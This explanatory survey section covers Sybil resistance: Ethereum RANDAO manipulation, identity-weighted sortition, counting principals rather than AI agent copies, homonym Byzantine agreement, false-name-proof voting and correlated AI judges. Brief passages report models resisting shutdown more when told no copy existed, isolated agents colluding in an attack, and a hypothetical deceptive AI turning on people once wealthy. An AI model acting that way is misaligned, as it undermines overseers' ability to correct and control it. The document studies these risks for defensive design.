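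Ethereum's source of randomness, RANDAO, gives attackers a similar choice. An epoch has 32 slots of 12 seconds, in each of which one validator may propose a block. Every block mixes a hash of its proposer's signature into a running value, and the value at the end of the epoch determines the proposers two epochs later. Each proposer has only one valid signature to add, but can leave it out by skipping the block. An attacker with the last *k* slots of an epoch can therefore choose among 2^*k* seeds, but forfeits the rewards for any blocks it skips.

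Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the largest share of blocks an attacker can gain in this way. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO*, then added a second method, in which the attacker secretly builds a short fork to displace an honest block and remove its contribution to the seed.

| Share of stake | Share of blocks by skipping (Alpturer and Weinberg) | Share by skipping and forking (Nagy and colleagues) |
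|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

The gains are small for most stakeholders, and there is no sign that anyone pursues them systematically. Nagy and colleagues examined Ethereum's blocks from September 2022 to October 2024. In 12,883 epochs, Lido's validators proposed all their end-of-epoch blocks, although skipping at least one would have brought them more slots. In the 80 epochs when they missed one, the resulting seeds gave them 746 slots, slightly fewer than the 752 expected by chance. These counts treat Lido as one entity, but its separate operators would have had to coordinate, which may be one reason they didn't pursue the gains.

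Manipulation can also achieve more at a particular moment than it does on average. *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* describes an epoch in which Lido had seven slots but could have had 16 by skipping blocks two epochs earlier. In *Slot a la carte*, Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025) studied attackers who want one especially lucrative slot and start manipulating seeds several epochs in advance. According to their summary, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a coalition with 33% of the validators would get the slot 99.5% of the time.

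Steering the seed is much less useful for capturing a committee than for winning a particular slot. Suppose an attacker has a third of the stake and the last three slots of an epoch, which gives it eight seeds to choose from. Each seed has a one-in-three chance of assigning it a particular slot, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96%. The chance that at least one gives it two-thirds of a particular 128-member committee rises only from 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. One reason designers allow such wide safety margins is that an attacker might be able to try many more seeds. With a billion, it would probably find one that captured the committee of 1,000 from the first example.

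The profits that proposers make by choosing and ordering transactions may increase their incentive to manipulate seeds. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) analysed this effect in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*. Skipping a block costs less if the next proposer can still collect some of the skipped block's profit, and attackers gain more if several consecutive blocks are worth more than the same number of separate ones. They found that longer epochs reduce the gain, and that sufficiently large penalties for missing blocks near the end of an epoch can make honest behaviour practically optimal. A verifiable delay function could stop proposers from choosing between seeds, because they would have to decide whether to publish before anyone could know the resulting seed.

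### What the lottery inherits

Sortition preserves whatever weighting it starts from, so it resists Sybil attacks only if that weighting already does. Suppose 1,000 honest people have one key each, an attacker has generated 3,000, and every key has the same chance of a seat. The attacker gets about three-quarters of the seats. In a committee of 1,000, the chance that honest members get the 334 seats they need to block a decision is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, the same figure as before with the roles reversed. A perfectly random seed, secret selection and key erasure would not change this, and more seats would only make the attacker's majority more certain.

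The draw therefore needs a list of keys with weights that extra identities cannot inflate. Algorand bases the weights on coins, so an exchange that votes with 12% of the stake gets about 12% of the seats on every committee. A network could instead give each personhood credential an equal chance, but an operator who rented 40% of the credentials would then get about 40% of the seats. Abraham and colleagues also show that without some earlier setup, such as a list of public keys, no protocol in which at most *C* participants send messages to everyone can reliably withstand more than *C* adaptive corruptions.

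Protecting the votes in this way does not protect the network that carries them. In Gilad and colleagues' prototype, an attacker could still join the message-passing network under any number of identities, a problem they left for later work.

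## Counting principals instead of copies of AI agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had 1.5 million registered agents within days. The agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts while humans watch. Researchers at the security company Wiz got into the site's unprotected database and found only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and the site could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

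One very large owner may skew the average. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz had told his agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million agents included those accounts, one person owned two-thirds of the network, and the other owners had an average of about 29 agents each.

Suppose 1,000 principals on a similar network run 20 agents each, and a newcomer registers 10,000. If the network counts instances, the newcomer has 10,000 of 30,000, which is exactly a third and breaks the one-third bound. If it counts principals, the newcomer is one of 1,001. Registering another million agents would raise the newcomer's share of instances to 98% but leave its share of principals unchanged. The other principals could start more copies of their own, but votes would then go to whoever could pay for the most computing.

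### What to count

A network could count instances, models, operators, legal owners or human beings. An operator runs an agent and can change its instructions, but may not own it. The table shows how many participants each method would give in four difficult cases, assuming all the agents in a case run the same model.

| Unit | An assistant starts 17 copies of itself for one task | A travel company's only agent books for two clients | One person runs 500 agents through 500 shell companies | An agent keeps paying its hosting bills after its owner dies |
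|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 18 | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Legal owner | 1 | 1 | 500 | 1 (the estate) |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 1 | none |

The first case, from *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), is a hypothetical assistant that copies itself to improve a home internet connection and also brings in models from several other companies. Counting each model as one participant would give several participants for one person's request. It would also give a single vote to millions of strangers who use the same model, and let anyone able to modify an open model create a new participant.

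The operator is closest to the unit a fault bound should count, because it can make all its agents vote the same way. The travel company could cast both clients' votes as it liked, just as Idena's operators controlled the accounts of the people they paid. But outsiders can rarely see who operates an agent.

Legal owners are easier to check, although one person can create many companies. Counting humans solves this if each principal can prove they are one person, for example with a personhood credential, but companies must then be traced to the people behind them. An agent with no living owner needs a different rule, such as requiring a principal to renew each agent's authority every few months and removing the agent's vote if nobody does.

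A workable compromise is to count the principals responsible for the agents, and to count several principals as one whenever there is evidence that the same party controls them.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying AI agents. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity divides the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can hold each unit responsible for what it does.

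They argue that thin identity is not enough because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop. Doing the same with AI agents requires knowing which agents belong together.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. Now suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will take the punishment while Betty keeps the proceeds, so only punishing both will work. The law therefore has to treat the twins as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second.

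Copies of an AI system could be in either situation. Arbel and colleagues cite a Palisade Research experiment in which several models resisted shutdown, and resisted more when told that no other copy existed. This suggests that some models treat their copies as a form of survival. Fault bounds face the same problem, because participants that act together have to count as one, even if each has its own key.

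Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners, which would give it a thin identity. Its first AI manager would hold a master key and could issue limited permissions to other agents. Whatever an agent did with those permissions would legally count as an act of the A-corp.

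Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. AI agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so a manager has reason to share full control only with agents that have the same goals. A manager that misjudges another agent's goals may lose the A-corp's assets, and badly organised A-corps eventually run out of money. The surviving A-corps should behave like single agents, and fines should influence them even if nobody knows how many AI systems they contain.

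This argument works better for businesses than for voting protocols. Competition removes badly run A-corps over time, but an attacker may need to win only one vote. An owner could also form many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs, capital requirements and the inconvenience of running them to discourage this. That is plausible when extra A-corps bring no benefit, but less so when each one brings a vote. A network should therefore count the owners in the registry instead of the A-corps.

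They also answer several general objections:

- **AI systems may not want or fear anything.** The proposal does not require feelings. It requires only that agents adjust their behaviour when a penalty makes their goals harder to achieve.
- **A deceptive AI could behave well until it is rich enough to turn on people.** Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would defend a legal order they profit from. The second reply is weaker if many A-corps run the same model and would turn at the same time.
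- **AI-run companies could come to own much of the economy.** They answer that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI developers, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money.
- **Criminals would benefit most.** The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms on these grounds. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration would make the owners easier to trace.

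They concede that voluntary registration would not be enough. Someone hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a money launderer would prefer not to check. They therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check the credentials of the agents they deal with.

### Votes for minds that can be copied

The agents discussed so far vote on behalf of someone else. If some AI systems came to deserve votes of their own, counting principals would no longer be enough to decide how many votes to allow. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider artificial minds that might have stronger claims to resources and influence than humans do, partly because they could be mass-produced.

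Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that human norms such as one person, one vote may not suit minds so different from ours. If digital minds greatly outnumber people and each has a vote, people become a tiny minority of the electorate, so a society must either accept this or change its democracy. An equal basic income has a similar problem, because with enough recipients it would fall below what a human needs to live.

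A comment in *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a LessWrong discussion about computer emulations of human minds, predicts that giving every instance a vote would lead to severe legal limits on copying. Another option is to divide votes, so that if a mind with one vote made 99 copies of itself, each of the 100 would have a hundredth of a vote. Copying would then add no voting power, just as splitting stake among many keys adds none. But a copy that had lived a separate life for ten years would still have only a hundredth of a vote, however different its interests had become.

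In a protocol such as PBFT, votes are there to limit what any one attacker can do, so copies of an AI agent under common control should count once. Political voting is a different problem because a political vote represents someone's interests, and two copies may each have interests that matter even if they always agree.

### Several instances under one name

If a network recognises only principals, all of a principal's instances might sign with the same key. Other participants would then know which principal sent a message but not which instance. *Byzantine agreement with homonyms* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2013) shows when agreement is still possible. In its model, *n* instances share ℓ names, and *t* of the instances may be Byzantine. A Byzantine instance can send any message but cannot change its name.

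In a synchronous network, agreement is possible exactly when ℓ > 3*t*. The method makes all the instances under one name behave like a single member of an ordinary protocol. Each round of that protocol becomes two:

1. The instances under a name tell each other what state they are in, meaning everything they would need to continue the protocol. They then all adopt one of these states by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order.
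2. They send the message that a single member in that state would send. Recipients keep at most one message from each name.

If all the instances under a name are honest, they see the same list of states, choose the same one and act as one honest member. A single Byzantine instance can disrupt this, so the method treats all the instances under its name as one Byzantine member. At most *t* groups can be affected, and ordinary agreement works if these are fewer than a third of the ℓ groups. At the end, every instance announces its result and adopts the one announced under more than 2*t* names, so honest instances that share a name with a Byzantine one also reach the right decision.

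Under partial synchrony, messages between two honest instances with the same name may be late. The instances can then choose different states and contradict each other, and to everyone else they look like one liar. Agreement now requires

ℓ > (*n* + 3*t*)/2.

At most *n* − ℓ names can be shared, so at least 2ℓ − *n* names belong to only one instance. The formula requires this minimum to exceed 3*t*.

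As a result, adding an honest instance can make agreement impossible. With one Byzantine instance and four names, four instances can agree but five cannot. To see why, suppose the names are 1 to 4 and consider three situations:

1. Two honest instances use name 1, one uses name 2 and one uses name 4. They all start with the value 0. The only instance using name 3 is Byzantine and stays silent, so the others must settle on 0 without it.
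2. Two honest instances use name 1, one uses name 3 and one uses name 4. They all start with 1. The only instance using name 2 is silent, and the others must settle on 1.
3. The only instance using name 1 is Byzantine. Names 2 and 3 have one honest instance each, starting with 0 and 1 respectively. Name 4 has two, one starting with 0 and the other with 1. Messages between the two honest instances that start with 0 and the two that start with 1 are delayed.

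In the third situation, the Byzantine instance sends the first pair the messages that both instances of name 1 would have sent in the first situation, so that pair settles on 0. It sends the other pair the corresponding messages from the second situation, so that pair settles on 1. With only four instances, name 4 could not have been in both pairs.

The attack depends on one Byzantine instance sending several messages to the same recipient in a round, so that it can imitate two honest instances. If each Byzantine instance can send only one message to each recipient per round, and honest instances can count identical messages, then agreement requires only ℓ > *t*, with or without full synchrony. The protocol can then count messages instead of names. It still needs one name without Byzantine instances, because the leader role rotates among the names and must eventually reach such a name. In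 all these cases, fewer than a third of the instances may be Byzantine.

### Forty principals with a thousand instances

Suppose 40 principals run 25 instances each, and every principal uses one shared key. The formulas, with *n* = 1,000 and ℓ = 40, give:

| Network | Condition | Byzantine instances that the network can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | ℓ > 3*t* | 13 |
| Partially synchronous | ℓ > (*n* + 3*t*)/2 | none |
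| Either, with one message per recipient per round | ℓ > *t* | 39 |

The 13 Byzantine instances in a synchronous network may belong to 13 different principals. The method counts a principal as one Byzantine member if any of its instances is Byzantine, so it also works if all 325 instances of those 13 principals are Byzantine. But 14 stolen instances exceed the bound if each belongs to a different principal, even though they are only 1.4% of the total.

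Under partial synchrony, tolerating even one Byzantine instance would require 502 names. The 40 principals could instead tolerate 13 Byzantine instances if each ran only one.

The limit of 39 holds only if something restricts how many messages each instance sends. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when faulty machines are merely malfunctioning. But a principal that controls both the software and the shared key can send any number of messages, so an outside party, such as a hosting company, would have to enforce the restriction.

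Giving each instance its own key avoids most of these difficulties. For each key, the principal signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to, for example, "principal 7, instance 3", so others can tell the instances apart and still recognise their common principal.

The simplest arrangement is for each principal to choose one instance as its voter. The 40 voters can then run PBFT, with 27 votes needed for a decision, and tolerate 13 Byzantine principals even when messages are late. The other 960 instances can work without voting.

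A principal could instead require signatures from 17 of its 25 instances before its vote counts. The instances would first agree on a vote, and up to eight could be Byzantine without controlling or blocking the result. An attacker would then have to steal 126 instances (nine from each of 14 principals) instead of 14.

Certificates help only if the network counts votes by principal. If it ran PBFT with all 1,000 instance keys as separate members, a principal could again gain votes by starting more copies.

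### Binding agents to a principal

A delegation credential is a signed statement that lets an agent act for its principal within certain limits. Suppose Alice wants an agent to buy supplies:

1. Alice signs a statement that contains the agent's public key, a spending limit of $100 and an expiry date.
2. The agent sends a shop its order, signed with its own key, together with Alice's statement.
3. The shop checks both signatures and the limits, and consults a registry to see whether Alice has withdrawn the permission.

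If the agent starts copies of itself, it can issue narrower credentials to them, such as permission to compare prices but not to buy. The chain of credentials always begins with Alice, however long it becomes, so a service can count everything the copies do against her account. Investigators can also use the chain to see who authorised what.

Rate limits should apply to the principal's account. If a forum allows each agent five posts a day, a newcomer with 10,000 agents can publish 50,000. If it allows each principal 100 posts a day, the newcomer's agents share the same allowance as those of someone with 20 agents.

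Deposits can make misconduct expensive. Each principal might lock up $1,000 and lose it if its agents break the rules. As with a flat entry fee, honest principals together must deposit twice as much as an attacker who wants a third of the votes. The deposit, like slashing, also deters only misconduct that someone can prove.

A signature shows that the sender has a key, but not who is using it or what program is running. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to establish both. A user proves that they are a real person, registers an agent on a blockchain and unlocks it with a biometric check. The agent then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it is running the registered program and a credential stating what the user has allowed. Because users must register before their agents, a service could also count users, provided nobody can register twice.

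Lin and colleagues argue that, for now, agents must be bound to people or organisations because AI systems have no legal status of their own. An A-corp would partly remove this obstacle but would need new laws, whereas delegation credentials can work under existing ones.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at almost no cost. They combine a fingerprint of an agent's model, a record of its behaviour, a key, and a time-limited delegation from a human, with collateral at stake. The fingerprint and the record can reveal that someone has secretly replaced the model, but not how many principals are behind a thousand identical copies, so counting principals depends on the delegation.

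### Standards in late 2026

Engineers have standard ways to grant programs limited access, but they have not settled what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes the discussions at IETF 127, a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The OAuth group maintains the standard that lets an app use someone's account without knowing the password. The WIMSE group works on identities for running programs, and an exploratory session called AUDIT dealt with tracing delegation from one agent to the next.

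A joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed how OAuth's identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from a running instance of it. An app on a million phones may have one identifier or a million. Agents that start subagents make this ambiguity worse, because a service has to decide whether it needs to know about the subagent, its parent, the principal or all three.

Standards for agents on blockchains are also at an early stage. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written for AI agents had reached final status, although developers often use drafts before then. One proposal, ERC-8004, provides registries for agent identities, reputations and validation results. Lin and colleagues object that such registries help others find and check an agent but do not tie its actions to a liable person. In August 2026,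 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* listed agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still had to fill.

Better identification could also harm privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Airlines, clinics and employers could combine their records if every agent's credential named its principal.

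Arbel and colleagues suggest treating credentials like payment cards. A shop would see that a credential is valid, and only investigators could ask the registry for the principal's name. This is enough for a purchase, but in a vote the network also has to know whether two agents have the same principal. The service-specific pseudonyms used for personhood credentials would work better for voting, provided that all of a principal's agents show the same pseudonym to a given service.

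### Hidden owners, stolen agents and disloyal copies

Counting principals moves the Sybil problem from keys to companies and people. In the example with 1,000 honest principals, an attacker needs 500 of its own to make up a third of the total. If forming a shell company costs $200, 500 of them cost $100,000. Arbel and colleagues note that many US states do not require limited liability companies to disclose their owners. Even where the law requires disclosure, the attacker can pay other people to appear as owners. Investigators may link the companies through shared payments or servers, but probably only after the vote.

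Stolen agents cause a different problem, because their credentials belong to honest principals. Moltbook's exposed database contained every registered agent's access token, so a thief could have posted from accounts belonging to all 17,000 owners. Counting owners would have made the posts look like they had broad support.

Subagents give thieves more targets. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested which participants in three coding systems could bring about 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. In the full-access mode of OpenAI's Codex, the main agent could bring about all 599 alone, and so could every subagent it started. If someone has 20 such subagents, an attacker who takes over any one of the 21 programs can bring about all of those outcomes. In the modes where a human or another model reviews requests, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes needed a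 second participant. Short-lived, narrow credentials also reduce the damage, and a principal who notices a theft can revoke them.

Agents may also act together without their principals' approval. METR (August 2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had communicated and jointly carried out an attack. Those agents all belonged to one company, so a count of principals would have correctly treated them as one participant. The count would fail if copies of the same model worked for 400 of 1,000 principals and coordinated against them. The network would count 400 honest participants while a single group of agents controlled 40% of the votes. Checking A-corps would not reveal this group, because each copy would work under a different principal's A-corp.

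## Combining votes, reports and endorsements that may come from copies

Counting principals requires knowing which principal is behind each identity. Organisers of online polls, product ratings and panels of AI agents often lack that information, but they can still look for a way to combine answers that gives nobody a reason to add identities, or for something better to count than identities. The methods that work depend on whether the answers are votes, which express preferences; reports, which give evidence about a fact; or endorsements, which vouch for someone.

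### Votes that nobody gains by repeating

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under other names. It satisfies participation if no voter can do better by not voting, and it is neutral if it treats all options alike. Majority voting is neutral and satisfies participation, but it is not false-name-proof, because one supporter of A can beat two supporters of B by voting three times. Picking a voter at random and adopting that voter's choice is not false-name-proof either, because each extra name gives a voter another chance of being picked.

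*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every neutral rule, including those that use chance, that is false-name-proof and satisfies participation. With some fixed probability, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin flip decides between them.

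With two options, the best of these rules picks the unanimous choice if there is one and otherwise flips a coin. As Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, an option with 100 votes against 1 then wins only half the time. With more options, even a unanimous favourite may lose. If there are ten, the random pair includes it only 20% of the time.

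A proof in Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, shows why so few voting rules meet both conditions. Suppose Alice has voted for A, and a second vote for A arrives. If Alice cast it under another name, false-name-proofness requires that it not improve A's chances. If it came from Bob, who agrees with her, participation requires that it not reduce A's chances, because otherwise he would do better by staying away. The rule receives the same votes in both cases, so the second vote must have no effect. By the same reasoning, 100 votes for A count the same as one. A result of 100 to 1 must therefore lead to the same outcome as 1 to 1, which a neutral rule can settle only with a coin toss.

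Bonifacio and Fioravanti state the proof for rules that do not use chance, but with two options it also holds for rules that do. The proof requires only a weak form of false-name-proofness, in which voters have no reason to cast exact copies of their own ballot.

An attacker with a million names always wins under majority voting, but under the unanimity rule can only turn any decision into a coin flip. A single honest dissenter can also force a coin flip under the unanimity rule.

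### Charging for extra votes

The result changes if extra votes cost something. In Wagman and Conitzer (2008), *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, each voter has one free vote and pays *c* for every further one, where a win for the preferred option is worth 1. If both options have votes and A leads by *x*_A to *x*_B, their rule lets A win with probability

min(1, ½ + *c*(*x*_A − *x*_B)).

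With *c* = 0.15, A wins 65% of the time with 3 votes to 2 and 80% of the time with 4 to 2. With a lead of four or more, A always wins. An extra vote adds at most 15 percentage points to A's chances, which is worth no more than the vote costs. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other neutral rule with the same protections follows the majority more closely.

The rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2*c*) votes. Such close results become rare as the electorate grows, so the majority's choice almost always wins in a large electorate. A later paper, *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014), lets the cost of additional identities follow any pattern.

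The cost *c* is the price of an extra account divided by what the voter has at stake. If an extra account costs $1 and the outcome is worth $10,000 to the most interested voter, *c* is 0.0001, and an option needs a lead of 5,000 votes to be sure of winning. That voter could buy 5,000 accounts to turn a tie into a certain win, but the improvement is worth exactly the $5,000 it costs. Someone with $20,000 at stake would profit, so the designer has to know the largest stake in advance. The rule also assumes that voters care about the cost, whereas a fault bound has to hold against Byzantine participants, who may buy the accounts at a loss.

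Supporters can also share the cost of an extra vote. If the vote is tied at 2 to 2 and *c* is 0.15, A's two supporters can each pay half, and both benefit from the 15-point rise in A's chance of winning. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such groups, but it gives each additional vote less effect the more supporters an option already has. With *c* = 0.15, an option with twice as many votes as its rival wins only about 60% of the time, whether 150 people vote or 150,000.

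### Reports that add no evidence

When a question has a right answer, such as whether a company will go bankrupt, the evidence behind the reports matters more than how many people send them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts. In the first, one analyst has read the company's accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second, all three make different arguments based on the same credit-rating report, so the group has one source rather than three, even though it may be as confident as the first.

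Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already held. Let Θ be the unknown fact, *R* the existing reports and *Z* the new one. Then *Z* is an epistemic Sybil if

I(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0,

where I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much *Z* reduces the uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has *R*. The definition does not depend on who sent the report or how they worded it. It also doesn't require an attacker, since an agent that honestly summarises another agent's summary can produce an epistemic Sybil.

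The text of the reports cannot always show whether they are independent. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, each report is right 70% of the time, and two reports both say yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is still 70%. If they are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

Someone who sees only the two reports has to give the same estimate in both cases, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

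### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested the effect of repeated reports with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first's, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. The memos had a typical error of 50, while the true revenue averaged 500.

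A simple program combined the model's reports as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, that share fell to 26.3%, because the combined estimate had barely improved but the program had narrowed the range as though the reports came from 32 separate sources. With 16 reports on 16 different memos, the range contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for 16 reports on one memo.

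Another program used information about which reports shared a memo, and its ranges for up to 32 reports on one memo were right 85% to 94% of the time. It fell short because it treated the model's errors on repeated readings of the same memo as unrelated, when they had a correlation of 0.719. Allowing for this correlation raised the figure to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the earlier program fail, but estimated the correlation from separate data.

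The correlation shows how little the extra readings were worth. If *m* reports have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the reports are worth as much as

*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent ones. For *m* = 32 and ρ = 0.719, this is 32/23.3, or about 1.4. That figure concerns what the memo says. The reports are worth even less as evidence of the company's true revenue, because they also share the memo's own error. Bara's figures put the total correlation at about 0.81, which reduces the 32 reports to about 1.2 independent ones. Further readings hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

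The assumption of equal correlations matters when some reports are copies and others are not. Suppose 31 of 32 reports are exact copies of each other and the last is independent. The average correlation is 0.94, and the formula gives 1.06 effective reports. That figure is correct for a simple average of all 32, but someone who knew which reports were copies could discard 30 and keep two independent ones.

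### Giving less weight to similar texts

If nobody knows where the reports came from, a system can still give less weight to those that resemble each other. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) developed such a method, clone-robust weighting, for news feeds in which a campaign may post thousands of versions of one claim. It needs a measure of the distance between posts. In the simplest version, two posts belong to the same group at a given distance if exactly the same posts lie within that distance of each. Every group gets an equal share of the feed, which is divided among its posts. The method repeats this for all distances up to a chosen limit and averages the results.

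Suppose a feed has 100 unrelated posts, and an attacker adds 50 exact copies of one of them. If all posts have equal weight, that post's share of the feed rises from 1% to 34% (51 of 150). Clone-robust weighting keeps it at 1%. Slightly different versions can gain a larger share, but the maximum depends on how much they differ, not on how many there are.

The method cannot distinguish real agreement from a campaign if the posts look the same. In a small simulation with 20 planted versions of one post, it reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users as well. It also treats posts farther apart than the limit as unrelated, so an attacker can evade it by varying the wording enough, which is easy with AI.

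Bara produced both kinds of error with a simpler program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. The experiment replaced the explanations with templates in similar or different wording and left the estimates unchanged. Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups the program found by 1.425. Basing four reports on four memos instead of one shifted it by only 0.040, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

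Adjusting the program's similarity threshold did not help. At every setting, the program either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo. The templates were deliberately artificial, so the experiment shows that this kind of program can fail badly but not how often it would fail on ordinary reports.

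Mistaking independent reports for copies does less harm in a news feed than in a forecast. Readers lose little if a feed gives six similar posts less space, even if six people wrote them independently. But a forecaster who treats six independent measurements as one discards most of the evidence. To avoid this, agents would have to record which documents they used. These records help only if the agents are honest about their sources, and an attacker can forge several documents as easily as several reports.

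### Ratings from an agent's own identities

An AI agent choosing between unfamiliar services may go by their ratings. Suppose a service has five honest ratings that average 60 out of 100. If its owner creates 15 identities that each report a successful purchase and rate the service 100, the average rises to 90.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all the ratings in the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains up to May 2026. The registries forbid owners to rate their own agents, but they check only the addresses listed as the agent's owner or operators, so an owner can rate the agent from another address. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. According to a measurement cited in *AgentValve* (2026), a single top rating lifts the median rated agent above 90, a typical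 threshold for trusting an agent.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose behaviour suggested coordinated Sybil identities:

| Blockchain | Share of reviewers flagged | Rated agents whose displayed reputation they affected | Rated agents with no valid ratings without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 26.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 96.2% | 86.8% |

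Limiting the influence of each identity does not limit the total influence of an attacker who can create any number of them. If 100 established reviewers have a weight of 1 each and newcomers have a weight of 0.01, then 10,000 new identities have as much weight as all the established reviewers together. Reducing the weight of newcomers further only means that the attacker needs more identities. Unknown identities must therefore have no weight unless something else restricts their number.

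*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Newcomers get a small fixed weight but cannot review other agents' contributions until they have a good enough record, so an attacker cannot create reviewers instantly. But Johnson expects agents to build a record much faster than people do, and an attacker could run thousands of agents that do useful work until they qualify. Johnson leaves a full analysis of attacks to later work.

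Another option is to count only payments connected to the buyer. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by the chains of payments that link it to buyers and providers in the buyer's existing trusted network. As in a trust graph, payments among an attacker's own identities have no effect on the rating unless a chain reaches them from that network. *AgentValve* uses the same principle to limit how much money an agent puts at risk. An attacker cannot increase the total amount that honest agents will risk on its identities by creating more of them.

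Ramji and colleagues tested their ratings on records of 66 million payments by AI agents. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent. This made manipulation about 23 times harder than under the usual method, which recommends what similar buyers chose. But the payments averaged about nine cents, and for a buyer who has spent $50 in total, 20% is only $10. New buyers also have no payment history to start from.

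### Separate principals with the same model

Binding agents to principals prevents one principal from posing as many, but agents with different principals may still make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

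The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges by the formula for effective reports, and to 2.16 by a calculation that does not assume equal correlations. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time if they had made their errors independently. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model reached 71.8%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer current, so the exact figures may differ today.

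Using models from different companies helps only to a limited extent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which made the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Johnson's protocol hides votes until everyone has voted, which stops agents from copying each other but cannot remove errors they share from training.

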